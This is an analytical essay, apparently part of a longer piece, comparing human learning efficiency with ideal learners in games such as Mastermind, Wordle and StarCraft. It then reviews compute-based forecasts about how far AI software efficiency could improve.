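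For this reason, Steyvers and colleagues estimated each person's assumptions as well as how closely the person followed the best policy. People differed in both, and some were better described by rules of thumb. The researchers mainly analysed choices rather than rewards, because the reward from a few turns depends heavily on luck. Their results show how people's decisions differ from the best ones, but not how many more turns people would need to do as well as the best policy.

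*Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, another study of bandit tasks, found that people's choices were best described by a learner that gradually forgets and plans only partly ahead. Forgetting would make the human-to-ideal ratio depend on the length of the task. Suppose a learner gives every past result 10% less weight after each turn. The weights add up to 7.9 after 15 turns, 9.6 after 30 and 10 after 1,000. This learner will never reach a level of skill that requires the equivalent of 50 fresh observations, so its ratio at that level is infinite, but a game of 15 turns would show little of this problem.

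### Mastermind

Mastermind is closer to an ordinary game, and a computer has found the best strategy. One player hides a code of four pegs, each in any of six colours, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes. The other player guesses a code and gets one of 14 possible answers, which gives the number of pegs that are the right colour in the right place and the number of others that are the right colour in the wrong place. The player keeps guessing until a guess matches the code, and we measure experience by the number of guesses.

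The simplest estimate of the ideal comes from counting answers. Two guesses can produce at most 14² = 196 combinations of answers, too few to tell 1,296 codes apart, while three can produce 2,744. The information bound is therefore

log 1,296 / log 14 ≈ 2.7, rounded up to 3 guesses

Koyama and Lai (1993), in *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy*, used an exhaustive computer search to find the strategy with the lowest average number of guesses, which is 5,625/1,296 ≈ 4.34. Using 3 as the ideal would therefore make people's ratio 45% too high.

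Part of the difference arises because three answers may identify the code, but the player still has to guess it. A fairer bound counts how many codes can be won at each turn. Only one code can be won with the first guess. Each of the 13 other answers can lead to a different second guess, so at most 13 codes can be won with the second and 13² = 169 with the third. The other 1,113 need at least four guesses:

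(1 × 1 + 13 × 2 + 169 × 3 + 1,113 × 4) / 1,296 ≈ 3.85

The rest of the difference arises because no guess divides the codes evenly. If all 14 answers to the first guess were equally likely, each would leave about 93 of the 1,296 codes. Koyama and Lai's strategy opens with two pegs of one colour and one each of two others. Four of the 14 answers to that guess cover 910 codes, leaving between 182 and 276 each. The first answer therefore provides 3.04 bits on average, compared with 3.81 for an even division.

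An information bound is calculated as if every observation were as informative as possible. The rules of a game may not allow this, so even an ideal learner may need more experience than the bound. Dividing a person's experience by the bound therefore gives only an upper limit on the ratio of the person's experience to the ideal learner's.

Using the best known strategy as the ideal can make people look closer to the ideal than they are. The Mastermind strategy that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1976 averages 4.478 guesses, which is more than the optimal strategy needs. Using it as the ideal would have made people's ratio about 3% too low.

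### How people play Mastermind

In *Knowledge acquisition and strategic action in "Mastermind" problems*, Best (1990) had 55 students play three games each. The four pegs of the code were always different colours, so there were 360 possible codes. The students averaged 6.8 guesses in the first game, 5.8 in the second and 5.2 in the third. Greenwell (1999) says in *Invitation to MasterMind* that this version takes about as many guesses as the full game. If the ideal average is also 4.34 guesses in this version, the students took 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 times as many guesses as the ideal.

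The real ratios are probably higher, because Best left out 11 students who didn't complete three games or failed to find the code within ten guesses in the second or third. If each of them had needed 11 guesses in the third game, the average would have been 6.4 and the ratio about 1.5. Even so, people are much closer to the ideal than a player who ignores the answers and tries all 1,296 codes in order, which would take about 650 guesses on average.

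Most of the students' extra guesses seem to come from errors in reasoning about information they already had. Greenwell reports that a player who guesses at random among the codes that still fit all the answers needs fewer than five guesses on average. The students needed almost two more in their first game. Best also asked 13 other students to write down their deductions before each guess, and only 44% of the deductions were correct in the first week. By the fourth week, 63% were correct, and the average number of guesses had fallen from 7.4 to 5.7.

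Best also describes experiments by Laughlin and colleagues (1982) on a version with 81 codes. An ideal player did best by opening with three colours, two pegs of one and one each of the others, and needed about 3.0 guesses, compared with 3.6 when opening with four pegs of the same colour. People did better with the single-colour opening, which requires less reasoning. They averaged 5.3 guesses with it and 6.0 with the three-colour opening. People therefore needed 1.5 to 2.0 times as many guesses as the ideal player, or about 1.2 to 1.5 times as many if the ideal player's totals leave out the winning guess, as they may.

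The word game Wordle gives a similar result. The player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are in the word and which are in the right place. According to *Effective Wordle Heuristics* (2024), the best strategy needs 3.42 guesses on average for the original 2,315 answers. Counting possible answers, as in Mastermind, gives a lower bound of 2.9. *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics at Word Guessing Games* (2024) cites a human average of 3.83 in English, about 1.1 times the best strategy's average.

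The best Wordle strategy also uses the exact list of answers, which most people don't know. But *Semantic, Orthographic, and Phonological Biases in Humans’ Wordle Gameplay* (Liang, Kabbara and colleagues, 2024) found that the meaning, spelling and sound of people's previous guess influence their next one, so some of the gap between people and that strategy probably comes from poor choices.

| Task | What the ratio compares | Human-to-ideal ratio | Orders of magnitude |
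|---|---|---|---|
| Poker chips | Observations needed for the same change of opinion | 2–5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Two lights | Trials spent watching | about 10 | 1.0 |
| Mastermind, 360 codes | Guesses needed to win | 1.2–1.6 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Mastermind, 81 codes | Guesses needed to win | 1.2–2.0 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Wordle | Guesses needed to win | about 1.1 | 0.05 |

### Why the gap may be larger in rich games

In all these tasks, people know more or less what the possible answers are. There are two bags, two lights or 1,296 codes. A newcomer to StarCraft has no list of possible strategies and has to invent them, and can't use evidence to support a strategy they haven't thought of.

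Suppose an ideal learner thinks of the right strategy at once and needs five matches to confirm it. A person who evaluates evidence equally well but thinks of the strategy only after 500 matches needs 505, about 100 times as many. A test that gave both of them a list of strategies to choose from would have shown no gap.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which each generation of players passed on demonstrations of how to solve a puzzle to the next. The best strategy required accepting losses early to earn more later. Only one of the all-human populations discovered it, and almost nobody in the other all-human populations mentioned it when describing how they played. In populations that had included machine players, about 30–50% of people in each generation described it. People could evidently understand the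 strategy once they had seen it, but they rarely discovered it themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much more practice they would have needed to discover it.

Forecasting also requires people to invent explanations. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a forecasting contest in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Few of the best participants were experts on the subjects they were asked about. One of their main techniques was to think of many things that could cause or prevent an event. Most people apparently miss a lot of what public information implies, but the contest doesn't show how much more information they would need to match the best forecasters.

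Small tasks could also overstate the gap. People rarely draw chips from a bag, while a new video game usually resembles things they already know, so players may think of the right idea quickly.

The 90 games that Tsividis and colleagues used are an intermediate case. Unlike the program EMPA, people had to come up with their own ideas about the rules. They still usually learned about as efficiently as EMPA, so they probably had suitable ideas already. But EMPA plans with only the most probable description of the rules, while an ideal learner would consider all possible descriptions, so people may be further from the ideal than they are from EMPA.

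### Limits for a game like StarCraft

For a rich game, it is possible to set limits on the ratio without knowing the ideal. Let E_floor be an amount of experience that every learner needs, and E_best the experience of the best known learner that reaches the same level from the same starting knowledge. Then

E_human / E_best ≤ human-to-ideal ratio ≤ E_human / E_floor

If the ideal learner must see at least one ten-minute match before it can play at a professional level, then a professional with 10,000 hours of experience has used at most 60,000 times as much as the ideal learner needs, or 4.8 orders of magnitude more. This limit is loose for much the same reason as an information bound. One match may be necessary, but nothing suggests that it is enough. If the ideal learner needed 100 hours, the professional would have used only 100 times as much.

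Nobody has shown that an ideal learner needs anything like 100 hours of experience. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no useful lower limit on the time an AI system would need to reach superhuman ability, and there doesn't seem to be one on the amount of experience it would need either.

The lower limit on the ratio comes from learners that do better than people. If a program with a person's starting knowledge reached professional level after 2,000 hours of StarCraft, the ratio would be at least 5. AlphaStar doesn't give a useful lower limit because it needed far more play than people do. EMPA's results don't give one for the games it played because it started with knowledge that people didn't have.

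Exceptionally fast human learners could also provide a lower limit on the ratio. If typical professionals needed 10,000 hours and a few reached the same level in 3,000, the typical professionals' ratio would be at least 3.3, as long as the fast learners didn't have better teachers or more experience of similar games. Without such evidence, the lower limit is 1.

The ratio for StarCraft is therefore between 1 and 60,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 245, but there is no reason to treat it as the best estimate.

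### If the ideal learner may read the manual

A manual can greatly change the upper limit. Suppose a complete manual lists every unit's speed, range and strength and takes five hours to read. A person who reads it will still need roughly 10,000 hours of practice to play professionally, because knowing the numbers is a small part of playing at that level. An ideal learner might work out a professional strategy from the manual alone.

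| Rule | Person (hours) | Ideal learner needs at least | Highest possible ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual, one match necessary | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 60,000 | 4.8 |
| No manual, seven matches necessary to see every unit | 10,000 | 70 minutes | 8,600 | 3.9 |
| Both read the manual, and reading time counts | 10,005 | 5 hours | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Both read the manual, and reading time doesn't count | 10,000 | 0 | no limit | – |

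The same manual can lower the limit to 2,000 or remove it altogether, depending on whether reading counts as experience.

Mastermind doesn't have this problem. Its rules are a complete manual, but the ideal player still needs 4.34 guesses on average, because the hidden code is new in every game and no manual can contain it. The nearest equivalent in StarCraft is how current opponents play, which a learner can find out only by watching or playing them. A researcher who wants a finite ratio should choose a target that depends on facts like these.

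### How to make a better estimate

Researchers could narrow these limits by measuring people and AI systems on the same new games. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Define a range of games and pick some at random that neither the people nor the AI systems have seen. Don't remove games because people find them too hard, as ARC-AGI-3's designers did, since this makes people look more efficient.

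2. Fix the starting knowledge. Give everyone the same instructions, ask the people which similar games they have played, and find out what the AI systems trained on. A system that has practised on thousands of similar games should be compared with people who have also played many of them.

3. Choose several target levels in advance, and record every action until people reach the highest target or stop improving. Include those who give up.

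4. Run the best available learners on the same games, with as much computation as the chosen hardware allows. Count only their actions in the real game, and report imagined practice separately.

5. Calculate a floor for each game. In a puzzle, this could be the number of actions in the shortest solution, since every player has to carry out a solution. In a strategy game, it could be the number of matches needed to see the necessary facts.

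6. Divide the median person's experience by the best learner's to get the lower limit, and by the floor to get the upper limit. Report both for each game.

People who give up can change the result a lot. Suppose ten people try a game. Six finish, in 100, 120, 150, 200, 300 and 500 actions, and four give up. The median of the six is 175. If the other four would have needed more than 500 actions, the median of all ten is 400. Leaving out the four who gave up would make the ratio too low by a factor of 2.3. If most players give up, the median is unknown, and the researchers have to either choose an easier target or pay people to continue.

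The practical ideal learner is a single procedure, so researchers should use some of the games to choose the best single program, then measure it on the others. If they test 50 programs and use whichever did best on each game, they will partly select for luck and for programs that happen to suit that game.

The results might look like this for three invented games:

| Game | Median person | Best known learner | Floor | Human-to-ideal ratio | Orders of magnitude |
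|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A | 400 actions | 200 actions | 120 actions | 2–3.3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Puzzle B | 900 actions | 1,500 actions | 90 actions | 1–10 | 0–1 |
| Strategy game | 50 hours | 10 hours | 10 minutes | 5–300 | 0.7–2.5 |

The best program on Puzzle B needed more actions than the median person, so the puzzle's lower limit is 1. The range for the strategy game is wide because its upper limit assumes only that a learner needs at least one match. A more efficient program would raise the lower limit, and a proof that players need information from at least ten matches would reduce the upper limit from 300 to 30.

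Testing more games would make the average limits more precise, but only a better learner or a better floor would bring the two limits closer together. If the lower limit typically varies between games by half an order of magnitude, 25 games would give its average to within about 0.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.26.

Few people would practise a new game for 10,000 hours as part of a study, so the targets would have to be levels that people reach in tens of hours. The gap between people and an ideal learner could be quite different at professional level. A professional has had years to think of good strategies, but may also have spent years repeating habits that an ideal learner would have dropped after a few matches.

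## Efficiency counted in computation, and what forecasters infer from it

Forecasters who ask how far AI could improve often measure learning efficiency by computation instead of experience. They count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a learner performs to reach a given level of ability. AI companies pay for computation, and counting it allows a rough comparison between a brain and a data centre. But a learner that needs little experience can still need a lot of computation, or the reverse.

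### From a human lifetime to the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts AI software about 12 orders of magnitude below its limit. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, and it labels this a rough research note. The estimate has five steps:

1. A brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years are about 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP.
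2. Training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP if GPT-6 exceeded GPT-4 by as large a factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than a person's, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude.
4. Better data and better algorithms could improve on human learning by another 4 to 10 orders.
5. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

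The range of 4 to 10 comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025). They list seven ways to improve on the brain and guess a factor for each.

| Improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Use a smaller network and more data | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| Spend more time on relevant material | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Improve the quality of the material | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
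| Remove the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Extend the differences between people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Find a fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Let copies share their thoughts directly | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven | 7,000–10¹⁴ | 4–14 |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and connections that change only in response to what happens near them, whereas training software can adjust every weight in a network according to the error in its final output. For differences between people, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would be like having ten times as much computation. They lowered the top of the total range from 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

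### Why most of this is not sample efficiency

The largest item in the table would save computation but make a learner need more experience. Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second, so a brain with 10¹⁴ connections gets 10⁹ data points in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 connections. The recommended ratio from the Chinchilla results is about 20 tokens for every parameter. If the same scaling law applied to brains, a far smaller network trained on more data could match a brain's performance using about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

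This network would have around 350 million parameters and, according to the scaling law, would need 7 billion data points, seven times as many as the person. If the saved computation were instead used to make the network more capable, so that it used as much computation as the brain, it would have about 70 billion parameters and need 1.4 trillion data points, 1,400 times as many as the person.

Some of the other items don't belong in the human-to-ideal ratio either. Better study material would reduce the experience needed, but the practical ideal learner must have the same access to the task as the person. Sharing thoughts between copies improves a team rather than a single learner. The remaining three items, which concern the brain's own design, together give a factor of 27 to 30,000, or 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Even these are guesses about computation, and nobody has shown that they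 would reduce the experience needed by as much.

Davidson and Houlden measure the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude "upwards", by how much more capable a system could become with a fixed amount of training compute, so the range doesn't compare two learners of equal ability. They think the limit "downwards", with ability fixed and compute shrinking, could be much closer. Ten orders of magnitude below 10²⁴ FLOP is 10¹⁴ FLOP, which they estimate a brain would do in a tenth of a second, and no learner could acquire an expert's abilities with so little computation.

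This distinction weakens the argument that past progress makes a potential gain of 10 orders of magnitude implausible. Researchers have measured a 100-fold fall over three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2, and they haven't found much larger gains at any fixed level of performance. These results measure downward progress, in which the same performance takes less computation, and there is less room for improvement in that direction.

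The guess of 13 orders of magnitude, five to reach human efficiency and eight beyond it, comes from a related paper. A reader doubted it, arguing that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a model of the world. Evolution has heavily optimised the first couple of years of that learning, the reader said, so better schooling would hardly change the total. One of the paper's authors agreed that eight orders sounded like a lot, but said that the possible gains easily added up to more than that and that the estimate was about ultimate limits. He also asked whether the reader would accept large gains from the age of five or six, and pointed out that the objection didn't address the brain's shortage of data.

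If the reader is right about the early years, his objection is stronger than he made it. Suppose two of the 30 years can't be shortened. Then perfect learning in the other 28 would cut the total by a factor of only 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. A computer could still reduce computation further by doing fewer operations for each second of the first two years, but this wouldn't reduce the experience it needs.

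Another critic asked why better data should be worth at most a factor of 300 and not 3 million. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and that the item for a better algorithm covered every improvement not listed elsewhere. He added that he had probably understated the uncertainty. The critic's question applies to most of the table. The lower ends of its ranges are easier to defend than the upper ends, because it's easier to argue that some improvement is possible than to say what the limit is.

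### How firm the first gap is

The estimated gap between AI and people depends on three uncertain inputs. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude. The next table shows how the gap changes if the brain does 100 times less or more computation than Forethought assumes.

| Training compute of the AI system | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
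|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 4.7 orders | 2.7 orders | 0.7 orders |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (AI that automates AI research) | 6 orders | 4 orders | 2 orders |
| 10²⁹ FLOP (projected GPT-6) | 7 orders | 5 orders | 3 orders |

The projection for GPT-6 was probably too high for a model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that by 2030 there could be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP (range 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰). Forethought's figure is at the bottom of that range. The largest published estimate for an existing model seems to be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Using that estimate instead reduces the gap from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but doesn't seem to have published its training compute.

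The gap is smaller because the row for Grok 4 lists a smaller training run, which doesn't show that AI systems have become more efficient. The comparison with a person holds only if Grok 4 is as capable as a person. If its training method would need 200 times as much computation to match people, the gap at that level would again be 5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought handles this by assuming that operations in the model and in the brain are equally useful, and accepts that they might not be. Davidson and Houlden make the same assumption about a system that automates AI research, but for them it follows from defining the system as one that replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then be running the equivalent of 900,000 people. With 10²¹ FLOP a second, it could run a million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, which is roughly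 the same number. Their result of 4 orders of magnitude, which they widen to between 2 and 6, therefore describes a system they specified, which nobody has measured.

It may look reassuring that Forethought's 5 orders are close to the gap in words between language models and people. The similarity is mostly a coincidence. Computation grows with both the size of a network and the amount of data, so

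computation ratio ≈ (AI parameters / brain connections) × (AI data / human data)

Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, combined with the brain figures above, gives a computation ratio of 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000. The gap is 5 orders of magnitude in data but only 3.7 in computation, because the larger brain does more work on each data point. If a company closed the data gap with a model as large as the brain, it would need only 5,000 times less computation.

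### Paying for data with computation

Many known ways of saving data require more computation. A developer can avoid finding new text by training on the same text four times, but this takes four times the computation of a single pass. EfficientZero and Dreamer train on a great deal of imagined experience for each hour of real play.

The computation needed to train a language model to the same performance rises steeply as the data shrinks. The corrected Chinchilla fit implies that halving the data requires a model 2.5 times as large and about 1.3 times the computation. Reducing the data to a quarter takes about 4.4 times the computation, and reducing it to a sixth takes about 90 times. Under this fit, enlarging the model cannot reduce the data to a tenth, however much computation is used.

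Some methods save both data and computation, such as Lee and colleagues' early training on cellular automata. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that developers will use up these easy improvements and increasingly need extra computation to save data. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, for example, takes a lot of extra computation before the main training can start.

This matters for forecasts because data and computation run short at different times. When data is scarce and chips are plentiful, a method that uses more computation to learn from less data is as useful as a real improvement in efficiency. But such a method doesn't support a forecast that depends on powerful AI needing little hardware.

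### Byrnes: a better algorithm and very little hardware

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes argues that training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's general ability to learn and act, could eventually be very cheap. He starts from four assumptions that he says he doesn't exactly believe: human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, that algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning, people could understand it but nobody does yet, and somebody will eventually find it. Given these assumptions, he thinks it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

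The cost estimate starts from the same 10²⁴ FLOP that Forethought uses. In her draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied it by an uncertain factor centred on 1,000, because current models need much more data than people and because human-made devices usually take more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She gave this approach a 5% weight in her forecast, partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and none had produced transformative AI.

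Byrnes replies that people could not have run an algorithm they didn't know. He also thinks the factor should be well below 1. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second already translates neurons into computer operations, so an extra penalty for human engineering would count the same inefficiency twice. A computer also wouldn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but takes far longer if it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a rhythm.

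Byrnes later guessed that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough, even for training from scratch. A card that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would take some 300 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could finish training within a year only if training needed at least 300 times less computation. Sample efficiency alone can't establish that, and Byrnes says it isn't his main reason. He relies more on his view of how much useful computation the brain does. The calculator example shows why simulating neurons may be wasteful, but not that avoiding it would save a factor of 300 for the whole brain.

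### Bouchard: no general intelligence soon

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from much the same gap. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard argues that general intelligence consists of learning quickly from little new data, and that a large stock of slowly learned skills cannot substitute for it.

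Bouchard argues that companies can't make up for slow learning with more data and computation. If they scaled up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as they already have, they would need five times the electricity the world generates in a year, according to a calculation by Toby Ord that Bouchard cites. Many skills also lack recordings to train on, since therapists can't publish their sessions and there may be no video of a factory worker using an obscure machine. Another problem is that the world changes. For example, StarCraft players who met AlphaStar repeatedly could study its habits, while AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed. Bouchard therefore thinks that even players who did worse than the program in a single evening would have the advantage over a month of matches.

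Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current algorithms lack something fundamental. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* originally described their conclusions as nearly opposite, but the sentence was changed after Byrnes objected that they sounded compatible. They differ over what not knowing the missing piece implies about timing. Byrnes expects that engineers could turn a newly discovered algorithm into industrial systems in perhaps three to six years. His reasons are that deep learning took about seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2, and that much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. Bouchard sees no particular reason to expect the discovery soon.

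But that is not enough to justify a probability below 0.1%. If the discovery were equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it came within seven years would be 0.7%, or seven times Bouchard's upper limit. Development would take more time, but Bouchard still needs evidence that the discovery is remote, not just a lack of reasons to expect it. Bouchard's case against scaling is stronger, because it concerns methods whose costs people can measure. Bouchard assumes there that models will keep needing thousands of times as much experience as people for each new skill. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against that assumption for short puzzles, though not for skills that take months to learn.

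### Knoche: most of the gap dissolves

Knoche argues in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that both of them read too much into the gap. Knoche attributes most of it to comparing educated people with blank networks, children who can see with models that only read, and large brains with small models. Familiar methods such as learned world models, synthetic data and larger networks could close most of the rest. Since these methods generally require more computation, Knoche expects training AGI to take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer GPU can provide. Governments could still limit dangerous training by controlling large collections of chips. Knoche is much less confident about running a finished model, which might fit on a single GPU.

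Knoche and Byrnes disagree about whether an unknown algorithm could save a great deal of both data and computation. Knoche's evidence is that researchers have searched hard for better ways to adjust a network's weights and still widely use Adam, a method more than a decade old. Learning rules modelled on the brain do worse on ordinary chips. They cope with slow, noisy signals that can't travel far, and a GPU doesn't have those limits.

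That evidence covers small changes to deep learning, while Byrnes expects something outside deep learning. He accepts that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doubts it for several reasons. People keep learning throughout life, the brain doesn't learn by imitation in the way a language model does, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. These differences make a different algorithm plausible, but they don't show that it would need little computation to run. A working demonstration on modest hardware would settle much more than further comparisons of existing systems.

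Knoche and Bouchard disagree about how new the missing parts have to be. Knoche thinks they are mostly known techniques that nobody has yet combined at scale, and Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft supports this. A reader of the essay pointed out that the parts of the transformer also existed long before anyone combined them, so we can't tell how long it will take to combine these parts just because they exist.

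### Patel: inefficient training can still pay

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that the gap is large and real, but thinks AI companies can earn enormous sums without closing it, because they spread the cost of training over many uses. Suppose a company spends $10 million on expert examples of one skill. If customers use the skill 100 million times, the examples cost 10 cents per use. If they use it only 1,000 times, the examples cost $10,000 per use, and hiring a person is probably cheaper.

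In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel therefore expects models to do well at common tasks and less well in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He considers software engineering one of those jobs and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He cites as evidence that data drives progress the fact that models with public weights trail the best private ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks they have never seen.

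Patel and Bouchard largely agree about how current models learn, but not about how much of the economy needs fast learning. Bouchard thinks nearly every job involves continual change. Patel thinks the need for fast learning varies between jobs, and takes the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that common tasks are worth a great deal. Revenue shows that customers pay for what models can do now, but it doesn't show how much of a job models can take over. Knoche sides with Patel and argues that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, this wouldn't prevent rapid automation wherever training and running a model cost less than wages.

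For the remaining jobs, Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that are less sample-efficient than humans could solve it.

### Davidson: let automated researchers find the algorithm

Davidson thinks they probably could. In an essay that Forethought published in 2026, he considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays roughly the same. He expects that by the end of it AI systems would learn real-world work from as little data as people need, or less. He sees four routes to this:

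- better algorithms for training from scratch;
- in-context learning that builds up new ideas as lists of numbers instead of words, so that the system can keep learning on the job;
- synthetic data and simulated practice, which stretch a small amount of real data;
- an entirely new approach, found by having many AI researchers search in parallel.

Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains even though trained networks transfer badly, so an algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work in a factory or a law firm. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both. Researchers developed the transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for a life of hunting, but people also use it to study string theory. Unlike evolution, companies could also test for transfer while developing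 an algorithm.

Davidson chose these successes, and other examples are less encouraging. With the same algorithm, EfficientZero V2 far outscored the human tester on Breakout but scored 0 on Freeway. However, his argument requires only one algorithm that transfers, and the human brain is proof that one can exist.

With such an algorithm, collecting data would be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. Companies might refuse to share their records, but he expects most to share them in return for high prices or exclusive agreements.

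Davidson's argument depends on AI research speeding up before the new algorithm exists. He concedes that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person does, and that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of their training has improved. He also describes a "paradigm tax": models would at first be worse at using a technique that an AI has just invented, because they would lack the millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about the transformer. He thinks the models could write their own examples, and would be surprised if the problems with data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

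Bouchard holds that no system can do real research unless it can adapt to change from little data. One of Davidson's readers objected more narrowly that judging which experiments are worth running requires fast learning, because the field keeps changing. If that is right, fast learning would have to come before the explosion that is supposed to produce it. Davidson answers that AI systems could match human researchers through numbers, speed and knowledge, while people kept doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. Neither side has direct evidence, because no company has yet automated all of AI research. A useful test would be to give models and human researchers a new technique described in one paper, and compare how soon each can improve on it.

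Forethought's orders of magnitude affect this forecast through r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Forethought starts r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and lowers it steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. About 58% of that starting range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1. A more distant limit keeps r above 1 for longer. With the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, the model gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18% chance for at least ten years. The most dramatic forecasts depend most on the least certain part of the estimate, which is how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's. When Davidson raised the top of that range from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of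 three years hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose noticeably.

Davidson and Knoche both expect sample-efficient AI, but they disagree about how much computation it will require. Knoche expects most of the savings in data to require more computation, but in Davidson's scenario the supply of computation hardly grows. A method that needed a thousandth of the data and 100 times the computation might be excellent for learning a rare trade, but researchers with a fixed number of chips could test it only a hundredth as often.
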